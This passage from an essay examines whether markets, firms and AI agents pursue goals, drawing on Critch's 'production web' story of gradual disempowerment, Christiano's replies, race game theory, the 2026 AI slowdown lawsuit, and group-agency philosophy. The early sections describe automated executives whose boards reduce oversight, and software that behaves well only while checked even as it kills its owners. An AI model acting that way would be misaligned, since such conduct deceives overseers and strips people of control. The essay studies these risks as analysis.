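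By now even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Critics can't make a case in court, because antitrust law relies on a standard of consumer welfare and consumers are getting very good deals. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The machines keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

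Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks automating to keep up. In the second version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. He also describes two countries that deter each other with threats of annihilation. A faulty warning system starts a war between them, whether a computer or a human officer orders the retaliation.

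In each version of the production web, the pressure to produce more and faster acts as what Critch calls a control loop. It favours quick methods over slow ones and so, eventually, machines over people. If he is right, we can predict that machines will end up running companies even if we don't know who will install them or in which order. Later writers developed the broader worry that people could lose influence step by step, which they called *gradual disempowerment*.

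The agreement between the versions is weak evidence that a real economy would behave this way, because Critch wrote them all with the same ending. One reader objected that Critch assumes firms always make the most efficient change available, when large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel.

Critch avoids calling these processes agents. He says one could define an agent as a process that runs across several host agents and keeps working when someone interferes with one of them, but he thinks the confusion would outweigh the benefit. He also thinks some of these processes are good, and supports, for example, a proposal to have private regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

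Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who helped Critch with the concept, uses "agent-agnostic" to mean that roles such as producer and consumer explain the major decisions in these settings better than facts about particular agents do. Someone trying to understand a failure would first ask whether the market has monopolies, whether regulators have been too close to the industry and whether workers have unions, and only then what any one firm might do. Roles could be the better explanation even if the people filling them differ a good deal. Judging how much those differences matter in practice requires evidence about real managers and officials.

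### A race between two firms

A small game shows what it would mean for roles to explain an outcome. Two AI companies each decide whether to slow down for safety or to race. In the table, the first number is what company A gets and the second is what company B gets.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

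Suppose both chief executives resign and the boards appoint two new ones with quite different personalities. If the payoffs are the same and the new pair each choose the best option for themselves, they will race too. An observer could have predicted this from the payoff table without meeting any of the executives.

But the numbers have to include everything the person choosing cares about. Suppose a chief executive counts each point for the other company as a fraction *w* of a point for their own. If the other company slows, slowing is worth 3 + 3*w* and racing is worth 4, so slowing is better when *w* is more than one-third. If the other company races, slowing is worth 4*w* and racing is worth 1 + *w*, so the threshold is the same. Two chief executives who each cared half as much about the other company as about their own would both slow down.

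So changing the players changes the outcome unless the new ones also care too little about the other side, or those who care more don't keep the job. The second condition is often plausible, because when only one of the two players cares enough to slow down, that player's company gets 0 and its rival gets 4. The losing company's directors may then remove that player, as the insurance company did with its soft-hearted head of claims.

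A binding agreement can change the outcome without changing anyone's character. Suppose the companies sign an enforceable contract that imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that races. A lone racer now gets 2 instead of 4, and if both race, each gets −1. Slowing is then better whatever the other company does. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, but a promise with no penalty does not change the payoffs.

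Different payoffs can help even without a contract. Suppose a company that races alone is likely to have an accident that lowers its payoff from 4 to 2. Each company would then rather slow down if it expects the other to slow down, but would still race if it expects the other to race. They could end up both racing or both slowing down, and a way to check on each other might be enough to get them to slow down, which is better for both.

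The companies may also face the same choice many times. If each threatens to race forever once the other has raced, a company that races first gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round. If the probability of another round is always *p*, the expected loss is 2*p*/(1 − *p*), which is greater than the gain when *p* is more than one-third. The threat is therefore more likely to deter companies that expect to compete for decades than one that believes the winner of the present race will dominate for good.

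### Christiano's objection

Critch's story ends with everyone dead. In the discussion of the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that competition alone would not lead to that outcome.

He accepted that competition makes firms produce a great deal, but argued that they can do so without valuing production. One automated steel company's software might aim to make as much steel as possible, while another's aims to benefit its shareholders. Both companies will automate, trade with the rest of the web and invest as efficiently as they can, but the second will spend the proceeds on what its shareholders want. If the web as a whole pursues an alien goal, some agent must hold that goal. Perhaps some company's software values production for its own sake, which would be an ordinary failure by its makers to align it. Or perhaps some new agent is spread across many companies, but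 Critch does not describe one or say how it would arise.

Christiano asked which decisions would lead an aligned company to stop serving its owners. An automated chief executive that wanted to help its board could explain to the board where things were heading. If machines can secure electricity for their factories, machines that serve people should put the same effort into securing drinking water. He also thought the argument would apply equally well to people who trade today, since they too produce a lot, but mostly to get things they want.

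Christiano thought that companies which spend anything on people do lose out to companies which reinvest everything, but very slowly. He estimated that if the average owner saves 99 per cent and you save 95 per cent, your share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows ten-thousandfold. The loss is even smaller on a simple model in which the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share saved. Your wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, so your share falls by less than a third. In both cases you would be thousands of times richer than when you started and could easily afford food and clean water.

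### Critch's replies

Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, when it comes in degrees. He argued that small shortfalls can add up, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This calculation applies only if errors compound and nobody corrects them. A shop whose stock records drift a little each month, for example, can correct them by counting its stock.

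Critch's account of why people might stop making corrections is more persuasive. At first, an automated chief executive meets regularly with its board, which corrects its mistakes. The meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so the board holds fewer of them. The software warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to carry on anyway. Every board would like all the others to stop cutting back, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch cites antitrust law as a reason. The boards are in the same position as the two companies in the race, except that what they give up is oversight.

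Critch, then, sees the failure as one of bargaining. Christiano agreed that aligned systems would not automatically be good at bargaining, but he said that the software in this story is simply misaligned. In his view, a system that behaves well only when someone can check, while understanding that its actions will kill its owners, is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Another participant suggested that they were really disagreeing about how much effort oversight takes. If a small team can fix the software in a couple of days, it seems only slightly misaligned to begin with, but if fixing it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better.

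Critch also argued that companies can cooperate more easily around a simple goal such as growth than around complicated human values. Christiano asked for an example, and asked why American and Chinese makers of the same product would cooperate better than the two countries do, when a firm that gives its methods away loses money to its rivals. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both would gain. They might, but firms that care about people could make the same deal, so the example doesn't explain why firms with simpler goals would win.

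Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, thought governments would step in. He argued that the United States, China and a few others could force a slowdown, and that they already regulate companies for far less serious reasons than human extinction. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, the advisers would warn them that they were about to die. The game partly supports him. If racing by either company kills everyone, a lone racer no longer gets 4, and both companies would slow down once they understood this. A race would end in extinction only if people missed the danger, noticed it too late, or, like the fish farmers, each took a step too small to make much difference by itself. Critch describes the last case when he writes about advantages that never look large enough to bring the leaders together.

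Christiano has the stronger argument about goals. Pressure to produce doesn't give an economy a purpose of its own, and something further would have to fail in the production web before companies stopped serving their owners. But his objection doesn't refute Critch's main point. In the race, each company can serve its shareholders perfectly and the shareholders still get 1 when they could have had 3. Serving shareholders also doesn't protect everyone else, or even always the shareholders themselves. As one reader pointed out, a company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where some of them live. The AI researcher Rohin Shah concluded, and Critch agreed, that the story depends on both poor alignment and poor coordination, and would no longer be very plausible if we fixed either.

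### The AI companies ask to slow down

In 2026 the people running the leading AI companies began to describe themselves as caught in a race. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees at several of these companies signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI worse.

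Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators on its own, but Amodei said the limits would need coordination across the industry. A coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The reasoning resembles that of the race game, where slowing puts a company at a disadvantage only if it slows alone. The evaluators also matter in the game because they would let each company check on the others.

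Rivals who agree to restrain themselves may break antitrust law, so Amodei also asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators and said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

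According to Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to join an "AI OPEC", a cartel like that of the oil-exporting countries. Hoffman thinks such a cartel is unlikely partly because technology executives seem to be competitive by nature. Gilbert would presumably look first to their roles for an explanation. Whichever is right, a slowdown that leaves out one strong company gives that company the advantage of being the only one still racing.

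On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves, which in their view replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

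In terms of the game, the plaintiffs would let a company make the move that may earn it 0 but forbid the private agreement that would earn both companies 3. Antitrust law deliberately keeps companies in a prisoner's dilemma because their customers usually gain. Two airlines that fix their fares, for example, escape a race that hurts them both, but their passengers pay more. The table shows only the companies' payoffs, so we can't use it to judge whether a slowdown would be good for anyone else. If racing endangers the public, the public gains from the agreement, but customers also have reason to worry about companies making that decision for them in private.

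Some critics doubt that the companies are as trapped as they say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that there is a race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If Miller is right, competition explains less of the companies' behaviour than their leaders imply.

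The Staffordshire potters got out of their race by asking for a law. After President Trump rejected calls for AI regulation in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation in November that included speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. Amodei also argued that competition can encourage caution. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He compares this effect to Smith's invisible hand. If caution attracts good staff and customers, companies may no longer put themselves at a disadvantage by slowing down. Amodei still supports legislation, and his evidence for this effect is his own experience of recruiting as Anthropic's chief executive.

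## The view that markets are not agents, though organisations may be

Christiano argued that if Critch's production web pursued an alien goal, some agent would have to hold that goal. Many philosophers and economists agree that a market can't hold a goal, but they disagree about whether the companies that trade in it can. Some think a well-organised company has beliefs and goals of its own, while others see only people acting in roles. A third group focuses less on whether institutions have minds than on how they process information.

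The best-known case for company minds comes from List and Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011). It begins with a problem about voting.

### Three directors vote on flood insurance

Suppose the insurance company's board of three directors must decide whether to sell flood policies in a new county. They agree that the company should sell if and only if its flood maps of the county are reliable and it has enough money in reserve to pay claims after a bad flood.

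| | Are the maps reliable? | Are the reserves sufficient? | Should we sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent. But if the company adopts the majority view on every question, it will believe that both conditions hold and reject what follows from them. Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*. His *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) takes a similar case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, in which three judges consider whether to grant a retrial. They should grant it if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the confession was not voluntary. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects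 each ground.

The company has to act, so it must give up at least one majority view. If the directors stand by their votes on the maps and the reserves, the company sells the policies even though two of them think it shouldn't. If they stand by the vote against selling, the company has to deny something most of them believe, such as that the maps are reliable.

List and Pettit proved a general result showing that this problem is not limited to majority voting, and the votes in the table show how it works. Suppose the board's rule looks only at how many directors support a statement, treats all statements alike and always takes one side or the other. Exactly two directors support each of these statements: the maps are reliable, the reserves are sufficient, and the company should not sell. If two supporters are enough, the company accepts all three statements, which together contradict what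 the directors agreed. If two are not enough, it accepts that the maps are unreliable, the reserves are insufficient and it should sell the policies, which also contradicts the agreement.

The board can avoid the inconsistency by giving up one of the rule's features. It could let one director decide everything. It could require unanimity, but then these votes would settle none of the questions. It could also vote only on the maps and the reserves and derive its decision from the results, which List and Pettit call the *premise-based procedure*. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes another method, the *straw-vote procedure*. The board votes on each question in turn and checks the result against its earlier votes. When it finds a conflict, as it would on reaching the question of selling, it discusses which vote to reverse. If nobody will give way, the board has failed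 to form a view and may have to dissolve.

The premise-based procedure can even produce a decision that no director supports. Suppose the directors add a third condition, that the regulator will allow high enough premiums, and each director doubts a different one of the three. Each condition then has two supporters, so the company sells, although all three think it shouldn't. A real board would probably notice and change its procedure. People may not notice so easily in a large organisation where separate departments settle the questions.

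List and Pettit conclude that a group which stays consistent has to develop a mind of its own. In their account, what the members do still fully determines the company's attitudes, but an observer can't work out what the company will decide just from knowing that two of the three directors oppose selling. The observer has to look at each director's views on all the questions together.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish that the company has a mind. A spreadsheet could apply the premise-based procedure, and nobody would think it had a mind. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of whether the dilemma commits social science to group minds, and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that we expect a consistency from individuals that majority voting can't always produce. On this view, the dilemma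 is useful for designing institutions but isn't evidence for or against the existence of group minds.

Procedures that keep a group consistent also give its members a reason to misreport their views. If the directors use the premise-based procedure and vote honestly, the company sells the policies, which director B opposes. B trusts the maps but can keep the company out of the county by joining C in voting against them. The company's official position is then that the maps are unreliable, though two of its three directors trust them. Someone who treated that position as the company's belief might expect it to commission new maps, but would probably be wrong, and would predict better by knowing B's motive. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, challenges List and Pettit's claim that group agents are real, and cases like B's make it harder to argue that group agents are needed to explain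 what companies do.

### Why a bond market is not a company

Reaching consistent conclusions is only part of being an agent. Pettit also requires *purposive flexibility*, the ability to pursue a goal by different means in quite different circumstances. A sunflower reliably turns towards the sun, but it adjusts only to changes in the sun's angle, so he does not count it as an agent. A robot that sets fallen bottles upright does count, because it can adjust to a bottle's size, shape and position.

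Many groups that act together lack this flexibility. Suppose strangers on a beach form a human chain to reach a drowning child. They share a goal and carry out a plan together, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if its members had been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. They would have needed a new plan, and perhaps none of them would have thought of one. A company, by contrast, has standing procedures for making plans.

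Pettit holds that a group agent's pursuit of its goals must be robust in two ways. It must be *situationally robust*, meaning it would continue if circumstances changed, and *internally robust*, meaning it would continue if members changed their minds or were replaced. The insurance company seems to meet both conditions. It adapts to storms and to its rivals' troubles, and its claims policy has outlasted everyone who worked there in 1995.

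Commentators often describe markets in the same way, saying that the bond market fears inflation or has lost patience with a government. Pettit regards the bond market as only a network of traders, and such remarks as shorthand for what many of those traders are doing. In September 2022, for example, the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The price of its bonds fell sharply, and within four weeks the government had abandoned most of the cuts. Some pension funds sold bonds because they urgently needed cash, and other investors sold because they expected the price to fall further. The market appeared to punish the government until it backed down, but none of the sellers had to want the tax cuts reversed, and nobody had the job of checking whether the pressure was working.

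The robustness tests don't exclude markets quite as easily as this suggests. If new people replaced every bond trader, prices would still respond to inflation, much as the price of bread recovers after a flood. It is harder to say what goal the market is pursuing. A bond's price encodes something like a belief, because it depends on what inflation and interest rates traders expect. But nothing in the market encodes a target price, and traders have no procedure for agreeing on one and dividing up the work of reaching it. Of List's three conditions for agency, the market therefore arguably meets the one about representing the world but fails the one about having a goal.

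People in a market also relate to the whole differently from members of a group agent. According to Pettit, a group agent's members must go along with what the group requires of them and accept that others will play their parts, unlike ants and bees, whose more or less mechanical behaviour keeps the colony going. A bond trader has to obey the law and honour contracts, but the bond market has no policy for the trader to go along with.

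In Pettit's theory, a group agent can act through people who dislike what it does, provided they know that their work contributes to it. Workers who join a company because the alternative is starvation still help to make up the group agent. A clerk who thinks a refusal unjust but signs it to keep the job is also a full participant. The group agent has less control over the clerk than the word "actuator" suggests, because the clerk could in principle stop.

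Members also need a way to find out what the group wants. Pettit takes his answer from Hobbes, who argued that people can form a group by letting a spokesperson settle its aims and beliefs. As long as the members go along with them, the spokesperson's announcements create the group's views rather than report existing ones. A board's voting procedure can also settle a group's views, without putting one person in charge.

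This lets companies make commitments, which markets can't do. Someone who breaks a promise may say that they misread their own intentions, but a company can't use that excuse, because its intentions are whatever it has authorised its board or chief executive to announce. Customers can hold it to its word, in court if necessary. In 2022 British ministers could talk to individual banks and pension funds, but nobody could have promised them, on behalf of the bond market, that prices would recover. Instead, the Bank of England steadied prices by buying bonds.

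Tallant and Pouryousefi, in *From Trust to Corporate Agency*, give another argument that corporate agents exist. Most theories of trust hold that we can trust only moral agents, and people speak and behave as if they trust corporations. But people also say they trust an old car, and they may mean only that they rely on it. Pettit's argument is stronger because it starts from something companies do that cars don't.

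### Corporations as AI systems made of people

In 2021 List suggested that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with people instead of electronics as the hardware. He thinks agency can have biological, electronic or social hardware, and expects the boundaries between them to blur. Stross had also called corporations AIs, but List's claim covers only groups that meet the conditions for agency, and it doesn't imply that they will behave like paperclip maximisers.

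List is also making a claim about what companies really are. Unlike Dennett, he treats successful prediction only as good evidence of agency, and thinks agency consists in meeting the three conditions. On his view, a company could fail to be an agent even if people found it convenient to describe it as one.

List made the comparison mainly to address a problem about blame. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company had terrible safety procedures and was sloppy at every level. Yet the legal system did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Philosophers call such a shortfall a *responsibility gap*. List would fill it by holding the company itself responsible, for instance by seizing assets or revoking its licence to operate. A clerk who knowingly carries out a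 harmful policy, a director who authorises it and a founder who designed the company badly would each still bear some of the blame.

He expects autonomous AI systems to create similar gaps, for example when a driverless car injures someone even though its makers, owner and regulators all took proper care. He tentatively proposes that regulators should allow such systems in high-stakes settings only if they can act as moral agents, or if someone has agreed to take on the liability.

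List also points out that people make up a company, whereas they only cause an AI system to exist. If everyone at the insurance company stopped work, the company could do nothing. An AI system can keep running after its designers stop work, so they would have to do something to stop it. List compares designers to the parents of an adult, who helped to shape that person but don't carry out the person's actions. The comparison between companies and AI is therefore less useful for judging how much the people involved can restrain the system.

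### Companies as people acting in roles

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig accepts that companies seem to act independently of the successive groups of people who work in them, but he doesn't think they have minds. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, Ludwig (2017) explains talk of corporate agency through *status functions*, which are functions that something has because people collectively accept that it has them. A banknote can buy groceries only because people accept it as money. A *status role* is a status function that belongs to a person, who performs it partly by acting intentionally in the role. When a clerk signs a refusal, colleagues, customers and courts accept the signature as the company's refusal, but on Ludwig's account the only agents involved are the people.

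If Ludwig is right, people can be replaceable without there being a group agent that replaces them. The clerks of 1995 and 2025 refuse claims in the same way because people have gone on accepting the same role. Ludwig could also explain why the directors replaced the soft-hearted head of claims with someone stricter. They too had a role, which included duties to the shareholders, and they were carrying it out. Pettit could accept that explanation and reply that this is how a group agent corrects itself. Much of the dispute is about whether a complete account of the roles leaves anything out.

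Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that groups are simply individuals who have synchronised their intentions. Spiegel relies on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved. Chimpanzees coordinate their movements when they hunt monkeys, but each wants the prey for itself, and the strongest usually gets the most. Early humans instead hunted with partners towards a common goal, and came to see that each task had to be done in a certain way whichever partner did it. Much later, in groups too large for everyone to know each other, people began to follow shared norms without arranging anything in person. If this is right, treating people as interchangeable in their roles is much older than capitalism or bureaucracy, and it began as a way of treating partners as equals.

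Spiegel then takes on List and Pettit, who argue that describing a group as one agent is often simpler than describing all its members. Spiegel replies that a description's convenience is no evidence that the thing described exists, and gives the example of thermodynamics. Its laws describe a gas more simply than an account of every particle would, but physicists can reduce them to statistical mechanics, which deals with the particles. But the example seems to support List and Pettit. Physicists who explain temperature by the motion of particles don't conclude that gases have no temperature. Similarly, explaining a company's goal entirely by what its staff do might only show what the goal consists of.

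Spiegel thinks the directors' votes show that the group has failed to form a view. The members can then relax their rules until they reach a result that most of them accept. Pettit agrees that a group can fail in this way, and his straw-vote procedure is one way to avoid it. Members who accept an outcome they voted against are also doing roughly what he means by going along with the group. The two accounts agree on what happens in the meeting but differ over whether it creates a new agent.

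Their disagreement matters more in practice when something goes wrong. The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook about $5 billion for privacy violations, above all in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy collected data on some 87 million users without their consent. List and Pettit think we need to treat the company as an agent to make sense of such penalties. Spiegel objects that a legal practice can't prove that an entity exists beyond the people involved, and that the fine may fall on an employee who loses a job or an investor who knew nothing. The possible harm to innocent people is a good reason to think carefully about who bears the penalty, but it is weaker evidence against corporate agents, since imprisoning a guilty person often harms innocent children, and nobody doubts that the prisoner is an agent.

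Pettit has defended group agents against three ways of calling them fictions. Some critics treat talk of a company's goals as a metaphor. But we can often say what a company would do to get its way, even after its staff have changed, whereas the metaphor about the bond market fails when we ask what the market would do. Other critics attribute the goals to somebody else, such as the owners or the board. That may be right for a firm with one domineering owner, and Pettit says that we might regard a group with a dictator as simply the dictator with more power. It is harder to attribute the goals to individuals when the board sells policies against the judgement of all three directors.

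Finally, a critic may say that a good theory of society could do without group agents. Pettit thinks we would then miss patterns that guide us when we criticise companies or sign contracts with them. That is not obvious, because a lawyer who shared Ludwig's view could still sign the contract and would understand it as binding whoever fills certain roles.

### Hayek on orders without a purpose

The economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished markets from organisations without relying on a theory of minds. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–1979), he defines an *organisation* as an arrangement someone has made to serve a purpose, such as a firm or a government department. A *spontaneous order* arises when many people follow general rules while pursuing their own purposes. Languages developed this way, and Hayek thought markets did too. Individuals and organisations use the market to get what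 they want, but in his view the market as a whole has no purpose.

Hayek disliked calling the market an economy. In the strict sense, he argued, an economy is something like a household or a firm, which divides its resources among its aims according to their importance. In a market, one person is trying to feed a family and another to open a nightclub, and there is no common scale for ranking the two aims. Hayek proposed the word "catallaxy" for the market order, to stop people from thinking of it as an enormous firm. In his terms, people make that mistake when they ask what the economy wants.

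His earlier essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) explains how people can coordinate without a common aim. Suppose a source of tin has disappeared or someone has found a new use for the metal. The price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it. Some switch to other materials, whose prices then rise, so people who have never bought tin also adjust. Hardly any of them know what caused the shortage, and they don't need to. The relevant knowledge is scattered among thousands of people, and Hayek doubted that any planner could collect it.

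Markets could have goals even if nobody designed them to. Natural selection has no purposes, yet it produced animals that do. Hayek's point that a market has no single scale of aims is more useful, because anyone who thinks the market has a goal then has to explain how it ranks a family's dinner against a nightclub. Economists have worked out conditions under which a market behaves as if it maximised some function, but real markets may not meet them.

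Hayek also argued that, since nobody decides how a market distributes income, it makes no sense to call the distribution unjust. But people do decide on the rules of inheritance, bankruptcy and employment, and can foresee some of the results. Parliament had the power to limit child labour when the Staffordshire potters could not do so by themselves, and if it had refused, it could hardly have excused itself by saying that nobody had intended the result.

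### Markets, bureaucracies and language models

In work published in 2026, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi group markets and bureaucracies with AI as *social technologies*, or systematic ways of reorganising relations among people. DeLong drew on their ideas when he called institutions "slow-AI", but Farrell and Shalizi draw almost the opposite conclusion from the comparison. They think that markets, bureaucracies and today's AI all lack intentions.

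Farrell and Shalizi start from the work of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who also studied how offices run. Simon argued that people have too little time and brainpower to find the best solution to most problems, so they look for one that is good enough. Institutions help by directing people's attention and simplifying the world. Farrell and Shalizi call this kind of simplification a *coarse-graining*, a summary that keeps some features and discards the rest. A price summarises the supply of tin, a census category summarises a household, and a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, summarises the patterns in an enormous body of text.

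The details a summary leaves out can affect who gains and who loses. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that distant buyers could order it without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators, where farmers sold their crops, learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a more valuable grade. Farmers felt that the elevator owners were cheating them but struggled to explain how. The grading system had no wish to harm farmers, and neither did most of the people who relied on it, but the elevator owners knew what they were doing. A complaint about a faceless system can sometimes become one about particular people once someone works out how the system operates.

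Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that bureaucracies optimise anything. American officials running public works programmes in the 1930s had to choose between helping the unemployed at once and reviving the wider economy. During the Second World War, the War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. No formula could determine how much of one aim to give up for the other, and officials at every level kept revising their aims and methods. This is a good reason not to assign a single objective function to a ministry, but a ministry could still be an agent, because people also have conflicting aims and change their minds about them.

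Farrell and Shalizi argue that it is a mistake to see large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making. In their view, a language model connects its users with the people who wrote its training text, somewhat as a library does, although the users feel they are dealing only with a machine. They add that an optimiser adjusts the model during training, but the finished model is not itself an optimiser. They also cite research in which models became less coherent the longer they reasoned.

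The comparison with a library suits AI agents much less well than it suits a model that answers a single question and stops. To make an agent, developers connect a model to tools such as a code editor, give it a task, and let it repeatedly act and receive the results. By late 2026 such agents often completed software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a payroll program that miscalculates overtime. The agent reads the code, suspects the part that handles tax and tests it. The test shows that this part works, so the agent searches elsewhere. If software it needs is missing, it installs a substitute. It keeps going until the program gives the right figures. Like the kitchen robot looking for tea, the agent has a picture of its surroundings that can be mistaken, and correcting the picture changes what it does next. Its searches, edits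 and tests have little in common except their bearing on the repair. Bennett thought this kind of pattern would justify attributing a goal.

An agent of this kind meets List's three conditions at least as clearly as the insurance company does, and much more clearly than the bond market. The agent can act intentionally even if the goal is really the user's, as Farrell and Shalizi could reply, just as a soldier acts intentionally when carrying out someone else's order. Their doubts about coherence are more serious, since an agent whose errors accumulated at random would be bad at pursuing anything for long. An agent that finishes a day's work must be catching enough of its errors to keep pursuing its goal. This is easier when a test shows whether the program works than when people disagree about what success would be, as they do in a ministry.

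Completing a task does not show that an AI system has lasting purposes of its own. Farrell and Shalizi may be right that many AI systems lack them, but they can't establish this by pointing out that AI processes information as markets do. Companies also process information, and they differ from markets in most of the respects that Pettit cares about. AI agents could differ in the same way: a thousand of them might form a group agent if they worked on one proof with a shared plan and a way to settle disagreements, but they would form a market if they traded bonds for a thousand different clients.

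## Whether markets and firms maximise anything

Hayek argued that a market has no common scale for ranking one person's aims against another's. But economists have found such a scale in one simple kind of market, and it ranks people's aims largely by how much money they have to spend.

In a *Fisher market*, a model that goes back to the economist Irving Fisher, each buyer arrives with a fixed budget, the supply of every good is fixed, and nobody has any use for leftover money. The market is in equilibrium when each buyer gets the best bundle they can afford at the going prices and no goods remain unsold. Nothing in this definition refers to an overall goal. But in 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved that the equilibrium maximises a particular function, which *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (2022) calls a "deep result". The function is

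*f* = *B*₁ log *u*₁ + *B*₂ log *u*₂ + …

where *B*₁ is the first buyer's budget and *u*₁ is the first buyer's *utility*, a number for how much they value what they end up with.

### Two buyers and two kinds of fruit

Suppose a market has one crate of apples and one crate of pears. Ann values the apples at 2 and the pears at 1, and Ben values the apples at 1 and the pears at 2. Half a crate is worth half as much to them as a whole one. Ann has $3 and Ben has $1.

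In equilibrium the apples cost 8/3 dollars, or about $2.67, and the pears cost 4/3 dollars, or about $1.33. Ann buys all the apples and spends her last 33 cents on a quarter of the pears, which gives her a utility of 2.25. Ben spends his dollar on the other three-quarters of the pears and gets 1.5. Neither would gain by spending differently, because Ann gets 0.75 of utility per dollar from either fruit, while Ben gets 1.5 per dollar from pears and only 0.375 from apples.

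If Ann and Ben have $2 each instead, each fruit costs $2 a crate and they each buy a whole crate of their favourite. The table gives the value of *f*, using natural logarithms, for three ways of dividing the fruit.

| Ann's share | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | *f* with $3 and $1 | *f* with $2 and $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the apples | 2 | 2 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| All the apples, a quarter of the pears | 2.25 | 1.5 | 2.84 | 2.43 |
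| All the apples, half the pears | 2.5 | 1 | 2.75 | 1.83 |

The fruit and the tastes are the same in both cases, but moving a dollar from Ben to Ann changes which division scores highest. When Ann has three times as much money as Ben, a 1 per cent rise in her utility adds three times as much to *f* as a 1 per cent rise in his. How strongly each of them wants the fruit overall doesn't affect the ranking. Doubling all of Ann's valuations, for example, would add 3 log 2 to every number in the fourth column.

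An optimiser also has to move towards the maximum, and buyers in a Fisher market can do this by dividing their money in each round in proportion to the utility that each good gave them in the last. Suppose Ann and Ben first spend half their money on each fruit. Ann gets three-quarters of everything, Ben gets a quarter, and *f* is 2.15. Two-thirds of Ann's utility came from apples, so in the next round she spends $2 on apples and $1 on pears. Ben got a third of his utility from apples, so he spends a third of his dollar on them and the rest on pears. *f* rises to 2.46, and then to 2.67 after another round. Computer scientists have proved that buyers who follow this rule get closer and closer to equilibrium in markets like this one.

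Neither Ann nor Ben needs to know about *f* or about the other's tastes or budget. *Matching Markets* (2021) adds that a Fisher market of this kind has only one set of equilibrium prices and utilities, so the market's starting point can't change which prices and utilities it settles on. This is probably the best case for saying that a market maximises something, because the market increases *f* even though nobody in it has that goal.

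Few real markets are this simple. According to *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024), the classical results hold for any budgets only if multiplying everything a buyer has by some number multiplies the buyer's utility by the same number. Such buyers would spend the same share of their money on food whether rich or poor, but actual households spend a smaller share as they get richer.

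### Negishi's weights

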